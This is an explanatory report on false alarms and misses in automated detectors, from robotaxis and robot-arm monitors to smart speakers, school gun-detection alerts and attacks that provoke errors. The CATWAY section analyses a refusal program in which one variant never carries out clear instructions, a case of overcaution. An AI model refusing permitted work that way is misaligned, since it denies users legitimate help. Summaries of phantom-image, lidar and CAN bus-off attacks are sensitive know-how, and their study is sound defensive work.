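Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for confirmation from remote staff, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This makes sense because a single signal that looks dark could be a camera problem or a misreading, but when dozens in one district look dark, a power cut is by far the most likely explanation. Asking less often also means fewer human checks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often remote staff used to correct the cars, which Waymo did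 not report in its account of the outage.

### The same mistake in every car

Cars that run the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas human drivers make mistakes at different times and for different reasons. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping wrongly in any given hour. If the errors are independent, one car stops per hour on average, and the chance that ten or more stop in the same hour is about one in nine million. If every error comes from a single shared cause, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars stop together in one hour out of 1,000 and none stop in the others. The error rate per car is identical in both cases, so if a company reports only that rate, a city can't tell whether to expect scattered stops or the whole fleet stopping at once.

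Real fleets fall between these extremes. The 829 Waymo vehicles did not all stop, but Cruise's defects did extend across its fleet. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles after the San Francisco crash because a car that had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground might pull over when it should stay still. NHTSA also records an earlier recall of every driverless Cruise vehicle in the US for unexpected hard braking, a problem similar to the phantom braking in Teslas. An advantage of sharing one model is that one update can correct every car, and Cruise's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after its updates.

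Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a law school center that studies technology, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from the blackout, and suggested that staff may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans from operators, with stricter requirements for larger fleets.

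### Trying every response from the same moment

Researchers can rerun a simulation to find out what would have happened if a robot had waited, which is impossible with the Cruise crash. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test runtime monitors, programs that track a machine while it works and raise an alarm when they predict it will fail.

The simulated robots were arms that handle objects. Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled them by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers ran 1,562 attempts at tasks, each lasting up to 220 steps, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the robot and its software every eight or ten steps, then continued from each saved state several times, with small random disturbances to the arm. Sometimes they let the model continue, and sometimes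 they first ran a fixed recovery script in which the arm freezes, puts down anything it is holding, draws back and settles. They ran 128,340 continuations in total. As a check, they replayed the motion from 3,000 saved states, and every replay matched the original exactly.

A moment counted as recoverable if a response gave at least a 50 percent chance of finishing the task in the steps left. That chance was estimated cautiously because each moment had only a few trials. The last recoverable moment is the deadline for a useful alarm. In the harder set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. If the model carried on, only 14 of those failures had any recoverable moment, and the last one typically came around step 44. With the recovery script, 33 did, and the last one came around step 64. The other 33 failures were not recoverable with either response, even from the first saved moment.

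The script did not always help. When the researchers weakened the model by adding noise to its movements, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from 51 of 87 to 41. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on how the machine responds to it.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out when this is cheaper than never intervening. A failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, so catching it early saves only the robot's time. A false alarm wastes a reset and requires a new attempt, which may itself fail. Monitoring breaks even when the savings equal the waste, which gives a maximum false-positive rate, f*:

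f* = [b × (1 − m) × c × (T − t)] / [(1 − b) × (1 + C − c × (S − u))]

The top line is the time saved per attempt, and the bottom line is the cost of false alarms. Costs are measured in resets. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, with a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Base rate: share of attempts that fail | 13.7% |
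| m | Share of failures the monitor misses | 12.1% |
| c | Cost of one step of robot time | 0.00103 |
| T | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t | Average step at which the monitor flags a failure | 133 |
| u | Average step at which a false alarm comes | 62 |
| S | Average length the falsely stopped attempts would have had | 116 steps |
| C | Expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor | 0.297 |

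In 100 attempts, the monitor catches about 12 failures. Each catch saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, so together they save about 1.1 resets. One false alarm loses the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The monitor therefore saves more than it loses only if it raises less than one false alarm among the 86 attempts that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate below 1.01 percent. Its actual false alarm rate was 7.25 percent.

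Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step could have a false alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent, depending on the model and on when the false alarms come. Above that limit, needless resets waste more effort than the detector saves. The limit is higher when failures are more common. In tests where 34 percent of attempts failed, one of the monitors slightly reduced the effort needed to complete a task.

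The monitors did much better on the usual measures. The researchers evaluated real monitors on 15 combinations of monitor and test set, using three versions of AUC and two measures that account for the timing of alarms. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 resulting verdicts. When the test was whether using a monitor had a lower cost than never intervening, none of the 15 combinations passed. The verdicts overlap and are not independent experiments, but the gap is too wide to be explained by how they were counted.

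The data are part of the explanation. Every failure ran to the 220-step limit, so a monitor that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored the hand-movement monitor on an early part of each attempt, its AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Thresholds also carried over badly to new tasks, where one family of monitors set to give 5 percent false alarms gave 26.5 percent. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimize cost, the threshold in five of eight set-ups was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm.

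Sending the alarms to the recovery script, a gentler response than a reset, cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but the cost with a monitor was still not reliably lower than without one.

The study assumes that a reset is as much of a burden as ten typical successful attempts. Ten is a guess, but the conclusion about the hand-movement monitor stayed the same when the researchers varied the figure from two to 20.

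A more important assumption is that a failure only wastes time. In the simulator, a robot that fails breaks nothing and hurts nobody. If the formula included harm from failures, and alarms always came in time to prevent it, the hand-movement monitor would break even, despite its false alarms, once the average harm per failure exceeded the equivalent of about 0.6 of a reset. A robot arm working near a person could easily exceed that. But the monitor's alarms come at step 133 on average, and harm may come earlier. Stopping a real robot can also do damage, for instance when the arm is holding a pan of hot oil or lifting a patient. The limit of 2.0 to 3.3 percent therefore applies to robots whose failures waste time, not to robots whose failures injure people.

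### Safety filters that count both mistakes

A safety filter checks a robot's planned movements and changes or blocks those that look dangerous. A filter that is too lenient lets the robot hit things, and one that is too strict keeps the robot from doing its job. Several tests in 2026 measured both kinds of error.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a safety filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 66 to 27 percent and raised the share in which the robot finished its task without a collision from 29 to 50 percent. The robot finished its task, with or without a collision, in 63 percent of runs without the filter and 61 percent with it. That difference is too uncertain to show whether the filter lowered the completion rate or left it unchanged. This comparison measures needless interventions only indirectly, because a filter may ruin some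 tasks while rescuing others.

*VLPSA* (2026) describes a more cautious filter, which had a third as many collisions as a rival and about the same rate of safe success. On one group of tasks, it lowered the overall success rate but nearly doubled the rate of safe success. Some of its failures occurred because the filter treated the object the robot was supposed to pick up as something it must not touch.

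Better sensing can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that receive the exact state of the scene with filters that work from camera images and a written rule. The filters with exact information finished more tasks, with similar or fewer collisions.

These filters judge movements. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, judges the instruction before the robot moves at all, and a program chooses whether to carry it out, ask a question or refuse. The thresholds follow from a table of costs, which Derner presents as a statement of preferences rather than measurements:

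| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the program carries it out when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95 percent), refuses when that probability is below 40 percent, and asks when it is in between.

The program estimates these probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, feasibility and risk. In tests on written instructions, with no robot moving, it chose to carry out none of the 142 unsafe ones. That result is consistent with a true rate of unsafe choices on such instructions of up to about 2 percent. In many comparisons, the program's average costs were lower than those of simply prompting the model, and they were never significantly higher.

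A simpler version used only the ten votes. With two of six model set-ups, it never carried out a clear instruction. When the ten votes are unanimous, as they often are, every instruction that the model labels clear gets the same estimated probability. If that probability is below the threshold, the program carries out none of them. A safety test that counted only unsafe actions would not have revealed this problem.

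The penalty for asking is low only if someone is there to answer. If the penalties in the "ask" row triple, as they might when many robots are waiting for the same operator, asking is no longer worthwhile when the program is unsure whether an instruction is clear or unsafe. The program would then refuse any instruction with less than an 83 percent probability of being clear and carry out the rest, including some with about a one-in-six chance of being unsafe.

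## Homes, schools and personal devices: recordings, lockouts and police calls

When a factory robot stops unnecessarily, its owner pays for the lost time. Smart speakers, door locks and school cameras can make the same kinds of mistake, but the person harmed usually had no say in the threshold and may never learn of the error.

### Speakers that mishear their names

A voice assistant listens constantly for its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". A small classifier on the device scores the most recent sound, and when the score passes a threshold, the device starts sending audio to the manufacturer's servers. Some manufacturers run a second, larger classifier there, which can end a false activation, but only after the device has sent some audio from the home.

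In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to popular smart speakers, twice, in the US and the UK. At worst, there were 0.95 false activations an hour, which would be about 1,400 a year in a home where the television is on for four hours a day. On some devices, a tenth of the activations lasted at least ten seconds. Also in 2020, in *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues tested 11 speakers on television, news and other audio, and published more than 1,000 sounds that had activated them. "Election" could wake Alexa, and "Montana" could wake Microsoft's Cortana.

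*FakeWake* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021) automatically generated 965 such words for eight smart speakers. Retraining wake-word classifiers to resist these words also improved their performance on their original data, so some of the false alarms could be avoided without more misses. All three measurements are at least five years old, so they are weak evidence about the speakers on sale now. Manufacturers don't routinely publish their own rates.

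Misses and false alarms have very different consequences and affect different people. After a miss, the user repeats the wake word and perhaps complains. After a false alarm, the device starts recording and its light comes on, but nobody is looking at it. A manufacturer that listens to complaints will therefore tend to set the detection threshold too low to protect the household's privacy.

Most accidental recordings probably do no harm, because nobody plays them. But in 2018, an Amazon Echo recorded a family's conversation in Portland, Oregon, and sent it to one of the husband's employees. By Amazon's account, the speaker misheard a word as "Alexa", then took part of the conversation for a request to send a message. It asked aloud for the recipient, matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, and took something else for a confirmation. The questions were supposed to catch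 errors like this, but they failed because the people in the house didn't know they were talking to the device.

Company staff can also hear the recordings. In 2019 The Guardian reported that contractors who graded Siri's answers regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex, often after accidental activations. Apple suspended the grading and apologized. At the end of 2024 it agreed to pay $95 million, up to $20 per device, to settle a class action over accidental Siri recordings. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case about its Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In July 2025 a federal judge in Seattle let Alexa users sue Amazon as a class. The settlement amounts were negotiated and don't show how many people strangers overheard.

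A home camera can also violate privacy through a false alarm, as when it mistakes a neighbor for a prowler and uploads the clip. Misses matter more, because many cameras save video only when a classifier detects a person or movement. If the classifier misses a burglar, the owner gets neither an alert nor a recording.

### Records kept in case the machine is wrong

Engineers often need personal data to find and fix a classifier's mistakes, as with the impairment detectors that Congress wants in new cars. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* points out that a car could delete its readings on the device as soon as it no longer needs them. But a manufacturer may have to keep them to check the detector's accuracy, and a driver who wants to dispute the car's refusal needs a record of it.

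Better accuracy may also require more sensors. The forum notes that a breath sensor might attribute a passenger's drinking to a sober driver. A camera could help tell the two apart, but it would film everyone in the front seats. Drowsiness, distraction and emotional stress can look like intoxication to a system that monitors driving, so a detector that distinguished them would have to record a good deal about the driver's state.

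A recorded false positive can affect the driver after the trip ends. The forum mentions insurance risk scores as one possible use of the records. A car that wrongly refuses to start strands its driver for an evening, but a false reading in an insurer's file could raise the driver's premiums for years without the driver knowing why. Alerting the car's owner or a designated contact, one of the gentler responses the forum lists, would immediately share the false reading with someone else. Storing readings on the car and releasing them only when the driver contests a decision would avoid much of this, though engineers would then learn mostly about the errors that drivers complain about.

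### Locks that reject their owners

A biometric lock compares a fingerprint or face with a stored one and opens if the similarity score is high enough. Its false-reject rate is the share of legitimate attempts that it refuses, and its false-accept rate is the share of strangers' attempts that it lets through. For a lock, whose job is to detect strangers, a false reject is a false positive and a false accept is a miss. (Biometrics researchers often use the words the other way round, because they count a match as the positive result.)

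Google's Android *Compatibility Definition Document* sets limits for phone makers. For the strongest class of sensor, the false-accept rate may be at most one in 50,000, and Google strongly recommends a false-reject rate below 10 percent. The large gap makes sense because a rejected owner can try again or type a PIN.

At the recommended maximum false rejection rate of 10%, someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day would face about five rejections a day. After five failures in a row, the phone must pause fingerprint or face attempts for at least 30 seconds. This would happen to the owner once in 100,000 unlocks, or about every five and a half years, if the errors were independent, but they aren't, because a bricklayer's worn fingertips can fail on every try. Repeated rejection is a nuisance on a phone, but it could leave someone locked out overnight if their front door has no keypad or key.

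The false-accept rate also depends on how many people are enrolled in the lock. If an apartment building's reader compares each visitor with all 500 residents, and each comparison has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a false match, a stranger has about a 1 percent chance of matching somebody. With the same sensor on a phone with one enrolled finger, the chance is 1 in 50,000.

In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested face recognition programs from many developers and found that the rate of wrong matches often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of wrong rejections usually varied by a factor below three. A lock that meets its limit for wrong matches on average may therefore be far easier for strangers to open if its owner belongs to a group with many wrong matches.

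### When one account runs the house

Many household devices work only while their owner has an account with the manufacturer, and the manufacturer may close the account for reasons unrelated to the device. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in 2022 on a San Francisco father, identified as Mark, who had photographed his toddler's infected genitals at a nurse's request for a doctor to examine. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, a human reviewer agreed, and Google reported him and closed his account. He lost his email, photos and phone service, which also came from Google.

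The police concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore Mark's account. The investigator had been unable to reach Mark, the person best able to correct the false alarm, because Google's lockout had cut off his phone number and email address.

Fraud controls can also lock out legitimate users. In December 2025 Paris Buttfield-Addison, who writes books on programming Apple devices, redeemed a $500 Apple gift card that turned out to have been tampered with. Apple locked the account he had used for more than 20 years, which crippled his devices, and restored it only after the case drew press attention. The fraud check had detected a real problem with the card but wrongly flagged the victim as the culprit.

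A lockout can result from a person's report, without a classifier. In 2023 an Amazon driver reported hearing a racist remark from the doorbell of Brandon Jackson, a Microsoft engineer. Jackson concluded that the driver had misheard the doorbell's automated "Excuse me, can I help you?" Amazon locked his account for about a week, and his Echo speakers stopped working. Jackson could still switch on his lights because he had set up much of the house to run without Amazon.

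In all three cases the response was much broader than the suspicion justified. Evidence about a photo may justify blocking uploads while someone checks, but it is no reason to stop a phone from making calls. By the cost rule, suspending one function needs less certainty than suspending everything, so a company could act on weak evidence if it restricted only the relevant function. The EU's Digital Services Act helps a little with appeals by requiring online platforms to handle complaints about suspensions under the supervision of qualified staff and forbidding them to decide solely by automated means. Human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision, though, since a person had also looked at Mark's photos.

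### The alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system reported a possible gun. He had been eating chips with friends after football practice. The system, Omnilert, searches images from the district's security cameras for firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

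| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the district's rules, only its safety department could validate an alert and call the police. Other staff received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes."

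A November 2025 report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged it. The inspector general said that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

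The report also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, rather than to the chip bag itself. The company partly blamed the lighting on the bag.

The inspector general found no racial bias because the software looks only at objects and doesn't consider race. This doesn't fully answer the family's question. Software that has no information about race can still make more mistakes with dark skin in poor light, and ruling this out would require counting false alerts by group. Allen's grandfather also doubted that the principal would have called the police about white students, a concern about the principal's judgment that the finding about the software doesn't address.

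Four students sued on November 17, 2026, and their claims are so far only allegations. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) alleges that the alert gave a 90 percent probability of a gun and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. The group's case page, *Omnilert*, also alleges that the company's own reviewers missed the error before anyone at the school saw it, and that the principal sent on a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. The suit accuses Omnilert of negligence, the police of an unlawful search and the school officials of lacking adequate procedures. It seeks damages and a court order against using such systems until the county has better ones. The district is standing by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School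 District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

The inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, which fits the allegation about regular false alerts. If alerts commonly carried figures like 90 percent, those figures were not useful as probabilities. A harmless alert isn't always a software error, because the software may have correctly detected a gun, such as a police officer's holstered pistol.

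Even so, the detector's false-positive rate per image must be tiny. If it checked one image a second from each of the district's 9,500 cameras and raised 3,000 false alerts in two years, that would be about one false alert per 200 million images. Almost every alert would still be false, because real guns so rarely appear in view of a school camera.

### Guns found and guns missed

These detectors could help because a gunman may show the weapon before firing. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) cites a district whose system identified six real firearms. Julian Jones, the Baltimore County councilman who had demanded a review after the Kenwood incident, said officials had shown him examples where Omnilert helped prevent "bad outcomes," though the district's statement doesn't describe them. If one of those six guns would otherwise have killed someone,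 finding it would justify a great many false alerts that end with a two-minute review.

The best-known miss happened in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student fatally shot another student and then himself while Omnilert's gun-detection system was running. The district said the cameras had no usable view of the gun, though the system did respond to the weapons of officers who arrived later. A wounded survivor has sued Omnilert, arguing that the company knew or should have known how much its product depends on camera placement, distance, angle and light, according to *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. A detection rate measured on clear pictures of guns leaves out guns in a pocket or around a corner, which a school would also count as misses.

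There is little independent evidence on AI weapons detection in schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026).

New York City published figures from a different kind of detector, a walk-through scanner made by Evolv, after a month-long trial at subway stations in 2024. In 2,749 scans, the scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 4 percent of scans were false alarms, and about 9 percent of alarms were for a weapon. The miss rate is unknown because the police didn't search people who didn't set off an alarm.

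Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train Wi-AI, a weapons detector from a Carnegie Mellon spinout, but switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Meanwhile, lawmakers in at least three states have considered requiring weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools, according to Education Week (2026).

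### How people enlarge an error or contain it

Vendors present human review as the remedy for false alarms. Omnilert advertises "a very high level of reliability" when people confirm the alerts. The *2025 Report & Analysis of Visible Firearms* from its rival ZeroEyes says the company's analysts, many of them former police or soldiers, check each alert before schools are notified. But in December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes passed on an alert about a clarinet. The company said this was not an error because the student had been holding the clarinet like a rifle. Reviewers who fear that rejecting an alert could lead to a shooting will let doubtful ones through.

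At Kenwood, the district's safety staff reviewed the alert correctly within two minutes. The procedure required their review before anyone called the police, but any of the other 12 people on the list could also make that call. Suppose each of those 12 people wrongly acts on one canceled alert in 10,000. Over 3,000 canceled alerts, that would lead to three or four needless police calls. Shortening the list to three people would reduce the expected number to below one.

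The alert also lost information each time it was passed on. The reviewers had an image and a cancellation. The principal passed on the alert without the cancellation, and the officers responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which gave little hint that the report came from a computer. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. According to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, body-camera video shows officers doubting the alert at the scene, but they had already arrived with guns drawn.

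License-plate readers can lead to the same kind of police stop. An audit found that Los Angeles police cameras wrongly labeled 161 vehicles as stolen in August and September 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen*. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers held a woman and four children at gunpoint because a reader had matched her car's plate number to that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The officers could have caught the error by comparing the information on the screen with the car. The city later paid $1.9 million.

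The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that school executives and police train together twice a year. The students' lawyers want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. These changes would probably help more than training, because they don't rely on a worried principal noticing a text message.

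Restricting who may act has a drawback, because a principal who ignores the reviewers could save lives if they wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun. The lawyers' proposal would let designated reviewers agree to override a cancellation, but that takes time. The unofficial route was also slow at Kenwood, where the police would have arrived 19 minutes after the first alert if the gun had been real.

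## Attackers who provoke errors on purpose

Shadows made Teslas brake and a power cut stranded robotaxis by accident, but an attacker can look for inputs that cause such errors and supply them at will.

Measured error rates are a poor guide in that case because they are averages over the inputs that normally occur. Suppose the detector at the hypothetical water plant wrongly flags one genuine command in 10,000, always because of the same rare combination of settings. In ordinary operation that is one false alarm a year, but someone who can reproduce the combination can cause a false alarm every time. Similarly, a detector with a low average miss rate will miss every attack if all attackers use the one method it overlooks. More testing on ordinary data would only make these averages more precise.

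Some attackers try to cause misses so they can go unnoticed, like an intruder who keeps forged readings just below a plant detector's threshold. Others try to cause false alarms. A false alarm makes an automatic defense cut off the service it protects. Where people respond instead, enough false alarms wear them down until they ignore real alarms too.

### Pictures that stop a car

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether flat images could fool a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers. While Autopilot was driving, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road because a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a digital billboard advertisement. It also braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. The Mobileye gave false notifications about projected road signs.

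The researchers believe Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car acted on the camera's detection even when other sensors, such as radar, detected nothing. Under the cost rule, that policy is reasonable as long as phantom pedestrians are rare, but someone with a projector can make them common.

The tests don't show how current Teslas would react, but researchers still consider phantoms a problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes them among its attacks and notes that they exploit a model's intended ability to recognize things that look like objects. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses flat images that look solid from the camera's viewpoint. Engineers often defend a detector by training it on examples of an attack, but these illusions can vary in too many ways for the examples to cover.

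### Losing the car ahead for half a second

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) compares induced false alarms, or phantoms, with induced misses in a simulated car that uses lidar to detect other vehicles. One controller kept a safe following distance, and another applied emergency braking when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. The researchers first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each without interference, then repeated the scenarios while altering the detector's output in ways that earlier research had linked to attacks on lidar.

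| Injected error | Result | Without interference |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 seconds | Collisions in 27.3% of highway-following runs | No collisions |
| A phantom obstacle appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs | Emergency braking in 6.1% of all runs, always for real hazards |
| Distances appear 20% too long | Time to collision below 1 second in 18.7% of highway runs | Never below 1.6 seconds |
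| Detections flicker on and off | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs | None |

The collisions happened after the missing car reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and assessed the danger from scratch, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 18 meters in that time.

Phantoms caused errors more often, and in 73 percent of the false braking events the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The study reports no collisions with phantoms, as expected, but it doesn't count cars hit from behind. In 38.7 percent of affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds right after the braking. Comparing 27.3 percent with zero therefore understates the harm of the false alarms, which would fall mainly on the car behind.

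The 27.3 percent is the chance of a crash once an attacker has made the car ahead disappear, not the crash rate in ordinary driving. Because Ganiuly and colleagues changed the detector's output directly, the study also doesn't show how hard the attack would be against a real lidar in moving traffic. The baseline also has an unexplained inconsistency. If the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, a controller with a 1.2-second threshold should never have applied emergency braking, yet it did so in 6.1 percent of runs. The general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

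### Making a healthy part shut itself down

An older example uses a counter and a threshold instead of machine learning. The electronic units that control a car's engine, brakes and locks exchange messages over a shared network called CAN (Controller Area Network). Each unit adds 8 to a counter when one of its transmissions fails and subtracts 1 when one succeeds. If the counter passes 255, the unit classifies itself as faulty and disconnects, a state called bus-off. This keeps a broken unit from disrupting the others. The counter keeps rising only if more than one transmission in nine fails, which almost never happens to a healthy unit by chance.

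Cho and Shin (2016), in *Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable*, showed that an attacker who already controls one unit on a car's network can make another unit shut down. The attacker's unit interferes with the victim's messages, and the victim counts the failures as its own errors. On a test network of three units, the victim shut down in under 0.2 seconds in all 1,000 trials. Cho and Shin also tested the attack on a parked Honda Accord and a parked Hyundai Sonata. They raised the error counter of one of the Accord's own units in 13 of 15 attempts, and that of one of the Sonata's in 14 of 15. To demonstrate a complete shutdown on each car's network, they used a unit of their own as the victim.

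A car that loses a unit usually enters a "limp home" mode with reduced functions, such as limited engine speed. Adding authentication codes to the messages would not prevent the attack, because the interference destroys a message before any unit can check its code. An intrusion detector might pick up the errors but misclassify them as a wiring fault.

As of 2016, nobody had seen this attack outside the laboratory, but researchers have since extended it. *Who Killed My Parked Car?* (2018) points out that some units never reconnect after a shutdown, so an attacker could leave a parked car unable to recognize its owner's key. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 150 papers on CAN security. The original attack needed at least 20 rounds of interference, while newer versions need only one. Of the papers that propose defenses, only five mainly protect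 the network's availability, while 88 protect the integrity of its messages. Serag and colleagues also find that newer car networks share most of the underlying weaknesses, so replacing CAN would not solve the problem by itself.

### Terrain warnings at cruising altitude

The best field evidence of how induced false alarms affect people comes from aviation. A ground proximity warning system compares a plane's position with a terrain map and warns the pilots to pull up if they are about to hit something. Near war zones, armed forces broadcast false GPS signals, mostly to mislead drones and missiles. Airliners that pick up these signals may get a "pull up" warning while flying at a safe altitude. The airliners are usually not the targets, and the warning system uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but an attacker trying to wear people down would want the same effect on the crew.

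OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), the report of a working group with 950 participants, found that false signals affected about 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024, up from 300 earlier in the year. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a more recent estimate of 900 flights a day, which covers all GPS interference. Treeriya, a Thai Airways captain, counted false signals on 499 of 2,793 flights at the airline. "Pull up" warnings made up 32 percent of the recorded effects.

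The working group's summary, published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and describes an "increasing normalization of risk." Some pilots silence the warnings. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to turn off the system's look-ahead function at cruising altitude if their procedures allow it. That is sensible, because there is almost never any terrain at that height to warn about. The danger comes during descent, because the system may still malfunction after the GPS signal returns, and crews have learned to doubt it. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* reproduces the US aviation regulator's list of possible effects on pilots, including mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, stresses that the aircraft remains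 fully controllable. Hunt's article describes no crash that resulted from a crew ignoring a genuine warning.

### Choosing a threshold for the worst case

Engineers can allow for attackers when they evaluate a detector. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, proposed deciding first how far an attacker could push each error rate, then comparing detectors by their worst result within those limits. In their model, an attacker can change how often attacks occur, make a share β of the attacks that the detector would have caught slip past it, and make a share α of the harmless cases that it would have passed raise alarms. With m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate, as before:

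worst-case miss rate = m + β(1 − m)

worst-case false-positive rate = f + α(1 − f)

They tried this on a deliberately simple detector that raises an alarm when a computer program starts with an unusually long input. Their test data had 81,108 program starts, including 13 attacks. With the threshold at a length of 399, the detector caught all 13 and raised about 23 false alarms. At 773, it caught 10 attacks and raised no false alarms. They set the cost of a miss at 850 and that of a false alarm at 100.

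The lower threshold costs 2,300 in extra false alarms and catches three more attacks. It is worth choosing if those catches save more than 2,300, which depends on the attacker:

| Assumption about the attacker | Saved by the lower threshold | Extra false alarms | Better threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as in the test | 2,550 | 2,300 | 399 |
| Evades detection 10% of the time | 2,295 | 2,300 | 773 |
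| Evades detection 20% of the time | 2,040 | 2,300 | 773 |
| Evades detection 10% of the time and attacks twice as often | 4,590 | 2,300 | 399 |

False alarms that the attacker provokes hardly affect the choice of threshold, because they cause practically the same losses at either one. Evasion favors the higher threshold, because it reduces the number of extra attacks that the lower one catches for the same number of false alarms. More frequent attacks favor the lower threshold. The instruction to "assume the worst" is therefore usable only once someone specifies what the attacker can do.

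Cárdenas and colleagues assumed 10 percent evasion and chose the higher threshold rather than 399. (They print the higher threshold as both 773 and 799, but 799 is outside the range they tested.) On three other weeks of data, the cost per 1,000 program starts was 27.3 at the higher threshold. At 399, it was 69.3, compared with 28.3 in the original test.

This success was partly luck, because the calculation favored the higher threshold by only 5 in 2,300. No one in those recordings was adapting to the detector, and the extra errors came partly from ordinary programs that ran with longer inputs than before. The result is good evidence for leaving a margin when conditions may change, but weaker evidence that the method works against a determined opponent. Cárdenas and colleagues also warn that a detector tuned for a worst case that never comes may perform worse than necessary.

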